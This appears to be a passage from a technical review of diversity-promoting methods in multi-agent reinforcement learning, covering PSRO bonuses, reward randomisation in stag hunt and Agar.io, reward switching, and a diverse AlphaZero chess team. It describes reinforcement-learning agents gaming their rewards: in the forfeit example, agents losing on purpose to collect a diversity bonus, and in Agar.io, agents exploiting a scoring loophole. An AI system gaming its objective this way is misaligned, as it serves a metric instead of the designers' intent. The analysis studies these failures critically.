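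The results were much better in Google Research Football, a simulation of full matches with eleven players a side. These are the win rates of the agent trained with both rewards:

| Opponent | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Self-play | 74% |
| Plain PSRO | 78% |
| Rectified Nash | 80% |
| PSRO with the behavioural reward only | 69% |
| PSRO with the response reward only | 57% |

The main text reports an average win rate of 60 per cent, lower than all but one of these figures, without explaining the difference. The agent also had the largest goal difference against the game's built-in opponents. Liu and colleagues did not measure exploitability in football because finding a reliable best response there is too hard. The results therefore show that the agent beat its rivals, but not how it would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

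Performance was still sensitive to the weight of the response reward. An agent trained with a weight of 0.5 won 61 per cent of games against plain PSRO, while agents trained with weights of 0.2 and 1.0 each won just under half.

The behavioural reward helped in football, although it had been useless or harmful in the artificial game. A likely reason is that football is much harder to explore. Goals are rare, matches last 3,000 steps, and an agent may need an extra incentive to try unfamiliar play at all. In the artificial game, an agent can easily move to a new point on the plane.

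### When losing counts as diversity

Yao and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent for new payoff rows can encourage it to "deliberately lose" to obtain them. Liu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by applying the response reward last.

This can happen even when a useful addition is available. Suppose both players' pools hold rock and paper. The full game also contains scissors and forfeit, an action that loses 2 points to every other action. The table gives each action's results against the existing pool and its squared distance from blends of the rock and paper rows.

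| | against rock | against paper | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 4.5 |
| Forfeit | −2 | −2 | 5 |

The blend nearest to scissors is half rock and half paper, with results of 0.5 and −0.5. Scissors differs from it by 1.5 in each column, so the squared distance between them is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The blend nearest to forfeit is pure rock, at a squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5.

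The equilibrium opponent always plays paper. Against it, scissors earns a total of 1 + 4.5λ and forfeiting earns −2 + 5λ, so forfeiting earns more once λ exceeds 6.

The threshold weight of 6 is high, but it depends on how badly an agent can lose. If forfeiting cost 3 points, its squared distance would be 3² + 2² = 13, and it would earn more total reward than scissors at any weight above about 0.47. The bonus grows roughly with the square of the loss, while the game reward falls only in proportion to it. If forfeiting cost just 1 point, its squared distance would be 1, and scissors would earn more at every weight. Deliberate losing is therefore a bigger danger in games that score the margin of defeat than in games that record only who won.

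Yao and colleagues judge which additions improve the pool by *population exploitability*, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool's policies can achieve. It is essentially population effectivity with the sign reversed. With only rock and paper, the best mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. It loses an average of a third of a point per game to either paper or scissors, and no opponent can do better against it. Always playing paper, which is the equilibrium when both players are limited to rock and paper, would lose a full point per game to scissors. Adding forfeit leaves population exploitability at 1/3, since no sensible mixture would use it, while adding scissors lowers it to 0.

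The determinant-based measure makes the same mistake in this example. It gives the pool a score of 1.40 with forfeit and 1.25 with scissors.

Cooperative agents can similarly sabotage a reward they share with their partners when a side objective rewards them for doing so. Forfeiting does less damage in a competitive pool, because the equilibrium can assign the forfeiting policy zero probability, but the player has still used a round of training to produce a useless policy.

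### A wider spread of results is the wrong target

Yao and colleagues prove more generally that widening the range of payoff rows a pool can produce is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering its population exploitability. The forfeit example shows why it isn't sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, they use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has improved throws. Improved scissors, for example, does exactly as well as ordinary scissors against rock and paper, but beats ordinary scissors instead of tying with it.

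In this example, the player's pool holds ordinary scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and the opponent's pool holds rock, paper and a coin flip between them. No strategy in the opponent's pool plays scissors, so improved scissors has the same payoff row as ordinary scissors and would get no response reward. Yet adding it raises the score that the player can guarantee from 0.2 to 0.33 points a game. A coin flip between ordinary and improved rock has a new payoff row and would be rewarded, but adding it leaves the guarantee at 0.2 because improved rock does at least as well against every strategy.

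In another of their examples, a candidate beats both policies already in the pool and widens the spread of results, but adding it leaves the pool more exploitable than adding a different candidate whose results are a blend of existing ones. So the measure can fail even when no policy is losing on purpose. Exploitability depends on every opponent the game allows, but payoff rows cover only the opponents currently in the pool.

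### Distance from everything the pool can already do

Yao and colleagues replace the response reward with one based on behaviour. They compare each new policy with the mixture of the player's existing policies that behaves most like it, and the bonus is the difference in behaviour between the two. A policy that a mixture of existing policies can already reproduce gets no bonus, so relearning rock is no longer rewarded.

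The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the new policy reaches. Searching all the mixtures would be slow, so in practice the program samples some and uses the one nearest the new policy.

In the forfeit example, suppose that the existing rock and paper policies each choose scissors 1 per cent of the time and forfeit 1 per cent of the time. Any mixture of them then does the same. A policy that always plays scissors and one that always forfeits are therefore equally far from the pool, at a distance of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Scissors earns 1 + 4.6λ and forfeiting earns −2 + 4.6λ, so scissors is 3 points ahead for any weight λ.

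The new bonus no longer gives extra reward for bad results, but it still rewards useless behaviour. Once scissors is in the pool, the opponent's equilibrium is an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, against which every ordinary throw has an expected payoff of zero. A bonus weight of 0.5 would then be enough to make forfeiting the next strategy added. This would do no harm in such a small game, because the pool is already complete, but a large game may have many useless ways to be different.

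The method is guaranteed to converge if each round finds the best possible policy for the combined reward. If the pools don't yet contain an equilibrium, then for at least one player, the best response to the opponent's mixture lies outside what that player's pool can reproduce. This response earns more in the game than any policy the pool can reproduce, and it also earns a positive bonus, while those policies earn none. The policy with the highest combined reward must therefore be new, so the player's pool grows. If the pools stop growing, they must contain an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues note that rectified Nash has no such guarantee.

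This result is limited because plain PSRO also reaches equilibrium in finite games if every best response is exact, and because the guarantee doesn't say how many rounds the new method needs. Yao and colleagues also argue that a larger set of mixtures means lower population exploitability, but they prove only that it can't be higher. That is true when any strategy is added to a pool, even one that always forfeits. The case for the bonus therefore depends mainly on whether it speeds up training in practice.

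The experiments also depart from the theory. The distance is a complete measure only if the sampling opponent has some chance of taking every available action. Yao and colleagues instead used the current equilibrium mixture as the opponent, for efficiency. If that opponent never creates a certain situation, the bonus does not depend on how a new policy would behave in it.

### How well the replacement worked

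In Leduc poker, the final exploitability depended on the weight as follows:

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

Every bonus weight from 0.1 to 2 gave considerably better results than no bonus, but a weight of 5 gave worse ones. In a version of the game of points on a plane, the figures (multiplied by 100) fell from 40.9 without a bonus to 1.7 at a weight of 2, and rose only to 8.2 at a weight of 50. The useful range was therefore wide in both games, although Yao and colleagues give no method for finding it in advance. Calculating the bonus in Leduc poker took 7.9 per cent of the running time, far less than training the policies or filling in the payoff table.

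They also tested Goofspiel, a card game in which players with identical hands bid secretly for prize cards. Every fixed plan has a simple counter, such as bidding one rank higher. In an eight-card version, the final agent won 58 per cent of games against plain PSRO, 63 per cent against pipeline PSRO and 64 per cent against rectified Nash. Rectified Nash also lost to plain PSRO, winning 39 per cent of games.

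The comparison with payoff-based rewards is less complete. Yao and colleagues compared their bonus with Liu and colleagues' method and the determinant-based method only in simple one-move games, where the bonus did better. They had no code for Liu and colleagues' method in complex games, and the determinant-based method doesn't work with reinforcement learning at that scale. Nobody has shown that the bonus would beat Liu and colleagues' combination in football.

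### Tests by other researchers

The 2026 papers accept the theoretical criticism but give mixed evidence on behavioural measures as the replacement. *Simulation-Free PSRO* repeats the argument that a wider spread of results need not bring a pool closer to equilibrium. It also prefers behavioural measures for a practical reason, since they don't require the payoff table, which takes a lot of computation to build. Its method keeps a limited number of policies and discards a weak one whenever it adds a new one.

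In Leduc poker, the researchers added Yao and colleagues' bonus to this method and slightly outperformed the original version. They left the bonus out in Goofspiel because it didn't help when combined with their other changes. They suggest the particular game may be the reason, but the game alone can't explain it, because Yao and colleagues' complete method was the strongest existing method they tested in three-player Goofspiel.

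Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test in Goofspiel with thirteen cards. They trained plain PSRO and Yao and colleagues' version on the same number of game steps, using four rules for choosing the opponent's mixture. The figures are estimates of population exploitability:

| Rule for the mixture | Early, plain | Early, with bonus | Late, plain | Late, with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
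| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

"Early" means after 19 million steps and "late" after 154 million. The bonus slowed progress at first under every rule, presumably because making the new policies different also made them somewhat weaker. By the end it had clearly helped under two rules, but the late differences for Nash equilibrium and AlphaRank were within the variation between runs. Yao and colleagues used the Nash equilibrium rule in their card-game experiments, so the advantage they found there did not carry over to this larger version of Goofspiel. The test comes from the developers of a competing method, but it compares the bonus with plain PSRO under equal budgets.

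Their own method, Global PSRO, estimates usefulness directly. In each round, it trains responses to several mixtures of the pool. For each response, it trains an opponent to attack the pool with that response added, which gives an estimate of how exploitable the enlarged pool would be. It then adds the response that leaves the pool least exploitable, along with the opponent trained to attack that pool. In the forfeit example, an accurate estimate would be 1/3 for forfeit and 0 for scissors, so the method would choose scissors however unusual forfeiting looked.

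Global PSRO reached 0.046 in the thirteen-card game, less than a third of the best figure in the table. In tests on smaller games, much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the varied candidates but picked one at random. Adding a diversity bonus to help produce candidates, with weights between 0 and 0.1, still improved results clearly in Leduc poker, but less consistently in other games.

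## Changing the reward to reach strategies that ordinary training misses

The diversity bonuses used with PSRO add to the game's own reward. Another approach replaces that reward for part of the training, so that agents practise a slightly different game and then apply what they have learned to the original. Much of this work concerns games that are not zero-sum, where both players can do well or both can do badly. Such a game may have several Nash equilibria with very different payoffs, and agents can get stuck in a poor one.

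### Why two learners end up hunting hares

The standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between tracking a stag, which they can only catch together, and killing a hare, which either can do alone. Here is one set of payoffs for the player named on the left:

| | partner hunts stag | partner hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | 4 | −10 |
| Hare | 3 | 1 |

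Both hunters choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. Hunting stag together gives four times the reward of hunting hare together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 10.

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10 on average, and hunting hare earns 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Stag is better only if p is above 11/12. Untrained agents choose roughly at random, so p starts near a half, where stag is worth −3 and hare is worth 2. Both agents learn to hunt hare a little more often, which lowers p and makes hunting stag even less rewarding.

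*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on how often training can lead both agents to hunt stag. Each agent starts with a random probability of hunting stag, between 0 and 1, and then follows the gradient of its own payoff. For the payoffs above, the limit is 23/144, or 16 per cent. With small learning steps, the true chance is much lower, about 1 in 72, because the agents reach joint stag only if their starting probabilities add up to more than 22/12. In experiments with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, agents rarely reached joint stag, and they did so less often when the loss from hunting stag alone was larger.

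If the −10 is changed to +2, hunting stag earns 2p + 2 and hunting hare still earns 2p + 1, so stag is better by 1 point whatever the partner does. Agents trained in this altered game easily learn to hunt stag. They can then continue training in the original game, where joint stag is an equilibrium, so neither agent gains by switching to hare on its own.

### Practising in altered copies of the game

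A designer won't usually know which change to the payoffs will help. Tang and colleagues' method, reward randomisation, tries many at random:

1. Draw a set of altered reward functions.
2. Train a separate pair of agents in each altered game.
3. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best.
4. If necessary, train that pair further in the original game.

In most games, the reward is a weighted sum of a few terms, such as points for eating something and a penalty for being caught. The program keeps the terms and draws new weights, some of which may be negative. The variety comes from training agents on different rewards, so the method needs no measure of difference and no λ to tune. However, the designer has to know the terms of the reward, and some combination of new weights has to make the missing strategy easy to learn.

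For stag hunts, Tang and colleagues prove that if the program draws all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, N altered games yield a stag-hunting pair with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. For ten games, this lower bound is 99.4 per cent, however severe the penalty in the original game.

Many altered games produce useless agents, so testing them in the original game is essential. In a ten-round stag hunt with a loss of 50 for hunting stag alone, ordinary training gave a combined score of 20, which means both agents hunted hare in every round. A pair trained with a reward only for hunting stag together scored 74.8 out of a possible 80. Another pair, trained with a reward for choosing differently from each other, scored −470 because one agent hunted stag alone in every round.

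### The strategies that emerged

In Monster-Hunt, two agents share a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that chases whichever agent is nearer. An apple is worth 2 points. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2, but if they meet it together, each gets 5. Ordinary training produced pairs that only ate apples.

When apples gave no reward and meeting the monster alone carried no penalty, the agents learned to walk to a corner together and wait for the monster. When meeting it alone gave a small reward, they sometimes learned to find each other first and then chase it together, which is the best strategy in the original game. With the final stage of training, the full method produced the chasing strategy in all the runs. Agents trained with six other methods all earned less. One of those methods trained the same number of pairs on the original reward and kept the best, so the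 full method's advantage did not come simply from more attempts.

Tang and colleagues' largest test used Agar.io, an online game in which players steer cells around a dish and grow by eating smaller ones. Their version has two learning agents and some small scripted cells that flee. A single agent can hardly catch these cells, but two can surround them. Hunting together is risky, however, because the larger agent can eat its partner. The altered games varied the reward for eating the partner and the extent to which the two agents shared their rewards. In the standard version an agent loses points when it loses mass, and in the aggressive version it doesn't. These are the average rewards:

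| Training | Standard | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| With a prediction-error novelty bonus | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best of several ordinary runs | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best pair from the altered games | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| That pair after training in the original game | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard version, altering the rewards worked no better than choosing the best of several ordinary runs until the final stage, so its overall advantage was modest. The advantage was much larger in the aggressive version, which also produced the strangest strategies. In one, the smaller agent waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. In another, which the researchers called "perpetual", the agents took turns splitting into pieces and letting the other eat some of them.

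When one agent eats part of the other, the pair's total points rise, because the agent that eats gains points for the mass and the one that is eaten loses none. In the best pair, this happened about 0.9 times a game, compared with 0.4 after ordinary training. The pair also caught scripted cells together about twice a game, which agents from ordinary training almost never did. The score of 8.9 therefore reflects both better cooperation and a loophole in the rules.

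Tang and colleagues also trained a single network that received the reward weights as an input. It behaved almost identically whatever the weights were, apparently because the learning algorithm concentrated on the weights that made reward easiest to get. AlphaStar's single network did follow many plans, but it had first learned them from human games.

### Training an agent to adapt to its partner

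The policies from the altered games can also serve as training partners for a new agent. In each game, the agent plays with a randomly chosen policy from the set. It has no direct information about which policy was chosen, so it must infer this from the game so far.

In the ten-round stag hunt, Tang and colleagues tested this agent with partners that followed simple rules. It hunted stag in 9.3 rounds on average with a partner that always hunted stag, and in 7.3 rounds with one that copied the agent's previous choice. With a partner that always hunted hare, it still hunted stag in 3.6 rounds, though this varied widely. They conclude that the agent exploits all the partners they tried. With the original payoffs, this is hard to accept for the partner that always hunted hare, because each round of hunting stag alone loses the agent 50 points, and one such round should be enough to identify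 the partner.

The Agar.io results are more convincing. The researchers replaced the adaptive agent's partner halfway through each game. When a cooperative partner replaced a competitive one, the adaptive agent earned 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for an agent trained to cooperate and 1.1 for one trained to compete. After the opposite change, the adaptive agent earned 0.7, close to the 0.8 of the agent trained to compete. Scores varied widely between runs, and the paper's main text and appendix differ on which reward weights produced the competitive partner.

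### Finding one strategy at a time

Reward randomisation requires a reward that can be broken into adjustable terms. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) remove that requirement in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. They train policies one after another, and each policy has to differ from all the earlier ones.

The first policy comes from ordinary training. For each later policy, the program calculates how likely the earlier policies would have been to take the agent's actions in each game. It adds up −ln(probability) over the game, so a higher total means less familiar behaviour. If the total is above a threshold, the agent receives the normal game reward. Otherwise, it receives only a bonus for actions that the earlier policies would seldom take. For example, suppose an earlier policy turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability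 0.1 at each of three junctions, and the threshold is 3. A game with three left turns scores 0.32, so the agent receives only the bonus. A game with two right turns and one left turn scores 4.71, so the agent receives the game reward.

Unlike a bonus in a weighted sum, this bonus stops once a game is different enough, and then only the game reward counts. The cap on distance used in chess has a similar purpose. Zhou and colleagues see a problem with the reverse approach, which Zahavy and colleagues took when they set a minimum score for the walking figure. Equilibria in games with several players may have very different payoffs. In Monster-Hunt, for instance, a minimum based on chasing the monster could rule out eating apples, although that is also an equilibrium.

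Zhou and colleagues trained 20 policies in succession on Monster-Hunt. The pairs of agents learned strategies that included eating apples, waiting for the monster in a corner, waiting for it at an edge, and chasing it. Reward randomisation never produced pairs that waited at an edge. Without a bonus for the rejected games, reward switching produced only apple eaters, because the agent kept repeating the familiar strategy and most of its games earned no reward.

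Agents did not discover chasing when the only bonus was for unfamiliar actions. A pair can wait for the monster in many places, and each new place earns the bonus because the actions differ, even though the score is much the same. The researchers therefore added a second bonus. They trained a network on an earlier policy's games to predict the game reward, then gave the new agent more reward where the network's predictions were wrong.

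They also used small StarCraft II battles between a team of learning agents and the built-in opponent. In the harder one, two Colossi, large machines that can step over cliffs, face 64 Zerg units. Six policies trained in succession produced six strategies that the researchers judged distinct, with win rates from 84 to 100 per cent. In one, a Colossus blocked a mountain pass and drew the enemy's fire while the other shot from a distance. With each method limited to four policies, reward switching produced four distinct strategies in each battle. The other methods produced between one and three, and repeated ordinary training produced two.

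### When different actions make no difference

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in measuring difference by actions. A StarCraft unit that attacks and then moves looks the same to a viewer as one that moves and then attacks, but the probabilities of its actions differ at every step. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from football, in which a player standing idle at the back can choose actions at random without affecting the attack. This makes the team's behaviour very different by an action-based measure, so an agent could collect a diversity bonus without learning a new way to play.

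Comparing which situations the policies visit is only a partial solution, because overlap doesn't measure how far apart those situations are. Suppose three routes connect the same two corners of a park. One follows the northern edge, one runs a metre inside it, and one follows the southern edge. If the routes meet only at the ends, a measure of overlap treats all three as equally different. Recognising that the two northern routes are similar requires measuring the distance between them.

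Fu and colleagues therefore reward distance between the states that policies visit, where a state includes, for example, the positions of the players and the ball. In one version, the new policy receives a penalty of exp(−d²/2σ²) for being at distance d from a state visited by an earlier policy, averaged over those earlier states. The penalty is 1 at distance zero and about 0.01 at 3σ, so moving further away barely reduces it. In the other version, a network learns to score states so as to separate the new policy's states from those of earlier policies. Both versions raise the weight of the distance reward during training while the new policy is too close to an earlier one and lower it once the policy is far enough away.

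Fu and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, train one policy at a time. They train each policy without regard to later ones, so it could leave those too little room. But they prove that if policies trained this way need to be only half as far apart, they can earn at least as much total reward as the best set trained together at the full distance.

The reason is that if the members of the jointly trained set are all at least 10 units apart, no new policy can be within 5 units of two of them. Each choice therefore rules out at most one member, so at every step the program can choose one of the remaining members or something better. Training policies together was also harder in practice. In a test with five landmarks to reach, it found 2.2 of them on average, while training policies one at a time found 4.5.

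For football, Fu and colleagues distinguished strategies by the route the ball took between players. The table gives the average number of distinct strategies among four policies. The first task is an attack with three players against one, and the others use full teams.

| Training | Three against one | Counter-attack | Corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated ordinary training | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
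| Reward switching | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| State distance, fixed formula | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| State distance, learned score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In football, reward switching did no better overall than training four times from different random starts. It had done well in the StarCraft battles, perhaps because both units have to fight there and unusual actions are more likely to affect the result than in football, where most players are away from the ball most of the time.

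State distance did only slightly better than ordinary training in the three-against-one task. But with ten policies instead of four, the learned version found 5.7 passing routes, compared with 2.3 for reward switching. Some of the added variety did little to help win games. In the paper's counter-attack examples, the first three policies won between 44 and 55 per cent of games, but the fourth won only 17 per cent.

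In the StarCraft battles, Fu and colleagues estimated how widely the policies' states were spread and showed maps of where the units went, but did not count strategies. The fixed-formula version had the widest spread in both battles. In the harder one, it scored 0.072 and reward switching scored either 0.070 or 0.056. The size of this lead is unclear because reward switching's score and another method's are swapped between two tables in the paper.

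### Varying the attitude to risk

Jiang and colleagues train a population of agents without measuring how much they differ. The agents all play for the same reward but react differently to results that are better or worse than expected. When an agent corrects its estimate of future reward, it multiplies upward corrections by a parameter τ between 0 and 1, and downward ones by 1 − τ. Setting τ to 0.5 gives ordinary training, while at τ = 0.9 an upward correction counts nine times as much as an equally large downward one.

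When two outcomes are equally likely, the estimate settles at τ times the better one plus 1 − τ times the worse one. In the stag hunt, an agent whose partner hunts stag half the time therefore values stag at 14τ − 10 and hare at 2τ + 1. It prefers stag if τ is above 11/12, so a very optimistic agent could learn to hunt stag without any change to the payoffs. Jiang and colleagues did not try this, and both of their multi-agent test games were competitive.

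Five agents started training with τ values from 0.1 to 0.9. When an agent did badly, it copied the network and τ of a better one, and its τ then shifted at random by up to 0.2. In a simple volleyball game, an agent with τ = 0.9 stood further from the net and hit the ball lower than one with τ = 0.1. In a wrestling game between four-legged robots, an agent with τ = 0.3 spread its legs and crouched, while one with τ = 0.7 kept attacking.

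The best agent from this population played 200 games against the best agent from each of several others. It won 64, 59 and 48 per cent of games in volleyball and 58, 63 and 54 per cent in wrestling against three methods that reward differences in actions. It won 60 per cent in volleyball and 56 per cent in wrestling against a version of reward randomisation, and 53 per cent in both against PSRO, which took almost three times as long to train. With 200 games, chance alone can easily move a win rate by 3 or 4 points, so the smaller leads are weak evidence.

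The method that held it to 48 per cent in volleyball uses a determinant-based bonus. A plot of the situations each population visited showed clear separation between Jiang and colleagues' agents but no visible diversity for the determinant-based method, so a population can evidently produce a strong player without being varied.

### Who decides what counts as a strategy

Tang et al., Zhou et al. and Fu et al. all describe the strategies they found as human-interpretable. Tang et al. watched the games and counted events such as joint captures, then named the strategies. They do not report using outside judges. Zhou et al. say that watching recorded games is still the best way to tell strategies apart in complex multi-agent games.

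Counting strategies by eye involves a lot of judgment. In one of Zhou and colleagues' six StarCraft strategies, the Colossi stay together on the left side of a cliff, and another is the mirror image on the right. If these count as one strategy, the total falls to five, and the two strategies from repeated ordinary training also become one. The paper's own counts for ordinary training are inconsistent. One table lists two distinct strategies in this battle, while another lists one, and the accompanying text describes the policies as visually identical.

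Automatic measures have not solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues calculated a standard diversity score with a maximum of 1. Policies that looked identical scored 0.981, and sets with two, three and four visible strategies all scored 1.000. The measure of spread that Fu and colleagues used for StarCraft also failed in football. In the counter-attack task, repeated ordinary training scored higher on it than either version of their method, although its policies used fewer passing routes. Passing routes are easier to check than general impressions, but they leave out everything the players do without the ball.

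It is also easier to name a strategy after seeing it than to predict it. "Perpetual" describes what the Agar.io agents did well, but Tang and colleagues found the behaviour surprising. A stronger test of interpretability would be to ask people who don't know how the agents were trained to sort recordings into strategies, or to predict an agent's next move. Jiang and colleagues at least measured the behaviour they describe. Across 200 volleyball games for each of three values of τ, the agent's distance from the net rose with τ and the angle of its shots fell.

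## Chess: a team of AlphaZero players paid to differ

Variety is easier to check in chess than in Agar.io because chess openings have names and databases record how often grandmasters choose each move. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. Yet AlphaZero and other strong programs misjudge some positions that people can solve. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a team of AlphaZero players rewarded for playing differently from one another would handle such positions better than AlphaZero alone.

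### One network, ten players

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have scored well and plausible moves that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the line, the network estimates the result, and the search uses that estimate to update its score for every move in the line. AlphaZero normally plays the move with the most simulations. Training adjusts the network to predict the results of AlphaZero's games and to favour the moves that the search favoured.

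The team uses a single network with an extra input that selects one of ten players, numbered 0 to 9. The players share its weights, so training on one player's games can help the others. In total, the team plays as many training games as a single AlphaZero would.

Each player learns to maximise a mixture of two rewards:

**reward = λ × game result + (1 − λ) × side reward**

Player 0 has λ = 1, so it learns only to win. The other nine players share a lower λ. Player 0 therefore shows how the team can help a player that gets no diversity bonus. Such a player might also help people supervise the others.

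### A bonus with a target distance

The program measures how differently two players play by listing, for each position, the piece on each square and the remaining castling rights. (Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player who moves either piece first loses the right to do it.) It then averages these lists over each player's games, which shows how much time each piece spends on each square. The distance d between two players is the distance between their averages. The program compares each player only with its nearest teammate.

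In each position, the program takes every feature that is present and adds up how much more often the player has it than the nearest teammate does. It multiplies the total by 1 − (d/l₀)³, where l₀ is a target distance that the designers choose. Suppose, for example, that one player has a bishop on the square g2 in 30 per cent of its positions and its nearest teammate does in 10 per cent. The difference is 0.2, so the bishop contributes the following amounts to the side reward:

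| Distance to nearest teammate | Scaling factor | Reward for a bishop on g2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 l₀ | 0.875 | +0.175 |
| l₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 l₀ | −0.728 | −0.146 |

At half the target distance, the player earns more reward by doing more of what sets it apart from its teammate. At the target, the bonus disappears and only winning is rewarded. Beyond the target, the same habits reduce its reward, which pushes it back towards its teammate.

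The formula comes from the 2022 work on walking figures by Zahavy and colleagues, who modelled it on how atoms in a crystal repel each other at short range and attract at long range. The reward is the slope of a diversity score, 0.5d² − 0.2d⁵/l₀³. The score peaks at d = l₀, so the reward is positive below that distance and negative above it. They wanted a peak so that the bonus would not force a choice between strength and difference. The chess team has no minimum performance score like the one for the walking figures, so the limit on distance is its main protection against players that differ by playing badly.

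### Why the search needs the bonus too

The network learns its move probabilities by copying the search, so the side reward would never affect them if the search optimised only for winning. Zahavy and colleagues therefore added a third output to the network, which estimates the side reward still to come, and trained it on the side rewards that followed in actual games.

When a simulation reaches the end of a line, the search combines the two estimates using the same weights as the rewards, λ and 1 − λ. It also adds the side rewards that the player would collect along that line. Both the training and the search ignore side rewards on the opponent's turns. The search models the opponent as playing like the player, so it can't use knowledge of which teammate the player is facing.

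Players 1 to 9 keep using this modified search after training, whereas AlphaStar's side rewards applied only during training. When the researchers switched the bonus off for puzzle solving, the team gained less from having different players.

### How differently the players played

The players developed recognisable habits. Player 2 tended to castle early as White, while player 3 castled later and occasionally on the queen's side, which is less common. Most players pushed their central pawns, but player 5 tended to play a fianchetto, advancing the pawn in front of its king's knight and putting a bishop behind it on g2. Other differences were small. For instance, queens stayed on the board for 48 per cent of the game when player 0 was White, and for 52 per cent when player 4 was Black.

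Zahavy and colleagues also counted how many different moves the ten players chose in 3,233 standard opening positions. The number depended on how long they searched:

| Simulations per move | Different moves per position |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 2.45 |
| 100,000 | 1.65 |

Even when they differed most, the ten players chose only two or three different moves between them. Separately trained AlphaZero networks would also differ somewhat by chance, and Zahavy and colleagues give no matching count for ten of them, so it is unclear how much of this variety the auxiliary reward added.

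The researchers illustrate eight popular openings in which human players tend to choose different moves. The team's moves also varied in these openings, but grandmasters play all of them. A few are niche choices, such as one with the king's bishop in the Najdorf Sicilian. The overlap is partly because the bonus depends only on distance from a teammate, so a player can earn it with a move that thousands of people have played.

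### Strength, and choosing who plays

To reduce the number of draws in matches against an ordinary AlphaZero, grandmaster Matthew Sadler chose 74 opening positions that gave one side a clear advantage. Each player took both colours in every opening, using 400 simulations per move, and the researchers repeated the whole set 500 times. A draw counted as half a win.

| | Win rate | Elo gain over AlphaZero |
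| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 0 | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| Player 3, the weakest teammate | 53.08% | 21.4 |
| Team, with a player chosen by rule | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| Team, with the best player for each opening in hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

All ten players beat AlphaZero on average, so the bonus did not make the other nine weak. Player 2 was only 0.2 Elo behind player 0, well within the margin of error. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the players improved by training on more varied games and against one another. That is plausible, but they trained the full-size team only once, so the margin of error accounts for luck in the match games but not for variation between training runs.

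The additional 20 Elo came from choosing a different player for each opening. Player 0 was the best overall but not in any single opening, and player 2 did better than it as White. For each opening, the rule averaged every player's scores from that position over all but one of the 500 rounds. Among the players whose average was within 0.004 of the best, it chose the one with the lowest average, to guard against overestimating a player that had been lucky. It then counted that player's result in the remaining round.

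The rule therefore depends on hundreds of earlier games from the same opening against the same opponent, and it cannot be used to choose a player for a new opening or a new opponent. The size of the gain is uncertain. Three other rules, such as choosing the player with the highest average, gave only 40 or 41 Elo. In a smaller test, the researchers chose players using 90 rounds and tried them in 30 new ones, where they won 59.8 per cent. That is better than the main experiment achieved even with hindsight, so chance must noticeably affect these figures. A fairer comparison would also divide the openings among several separately trained AlphaZero networks in the same way.

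### Why AlphaZero failed at puzzles

In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose published a position in which Black has much stronger pieces, but they are placed so awkwardly that White can hold a draw. Experienced players see this fairly easily, but chess programs gave Black a large advantage. Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions of this general kind, including variations they composed. A program solves a position if its estimate of the result after searching is close to correct. The researchers also assembled a Challenge set of 15 puzzles, most of which require several correct moves in a row.

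To find out why these positions are hard, they used a smaller version of AlphaZero that took less than a day to train. It solved 3.64 per cent of the Penrose-type positions and 11.76 per cent of the Challenge set. They then trained it again, starting half its practice games from the puzzles, without giving it any solutions. It now solved 96.23 and 76.47 per cent. (These Challenge percentages fit a set of 17 puzzles, not 15.)

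A program may have memorised the positions it practised, so the researchers also tested AlphaZero on positions they had held back. After practising on 36 randomly chosen Penrose-type positions, it solved 88.24 per cent of the other 17. But most of those 17 resembled positions it had practised. When the researchers held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, AlphaZero solved only 11.76 per cent of them.

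So the network can represent the right answers, but it learns them only from positions similar to the test. Normal self-play rarely or never reaches such positions, since both sides are trying to play well from the usual start. Exploration was part of the remaining difficulty, because AlphaZero had to find a whole sequence of moves by trial and error in the Challenge set. Its score there rose from 76.47 to 88.23 per cent when it could also practise from the middle of each solution. More random moves in training raised the score to 94.11 per cent.

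A team could help because its players reach different positions in their own games, so a given puzzle is more likely to resemble a position that at least one of them has encountered. Superhuman Go programs have similar weaknesses, which opponents have learned to exploit.

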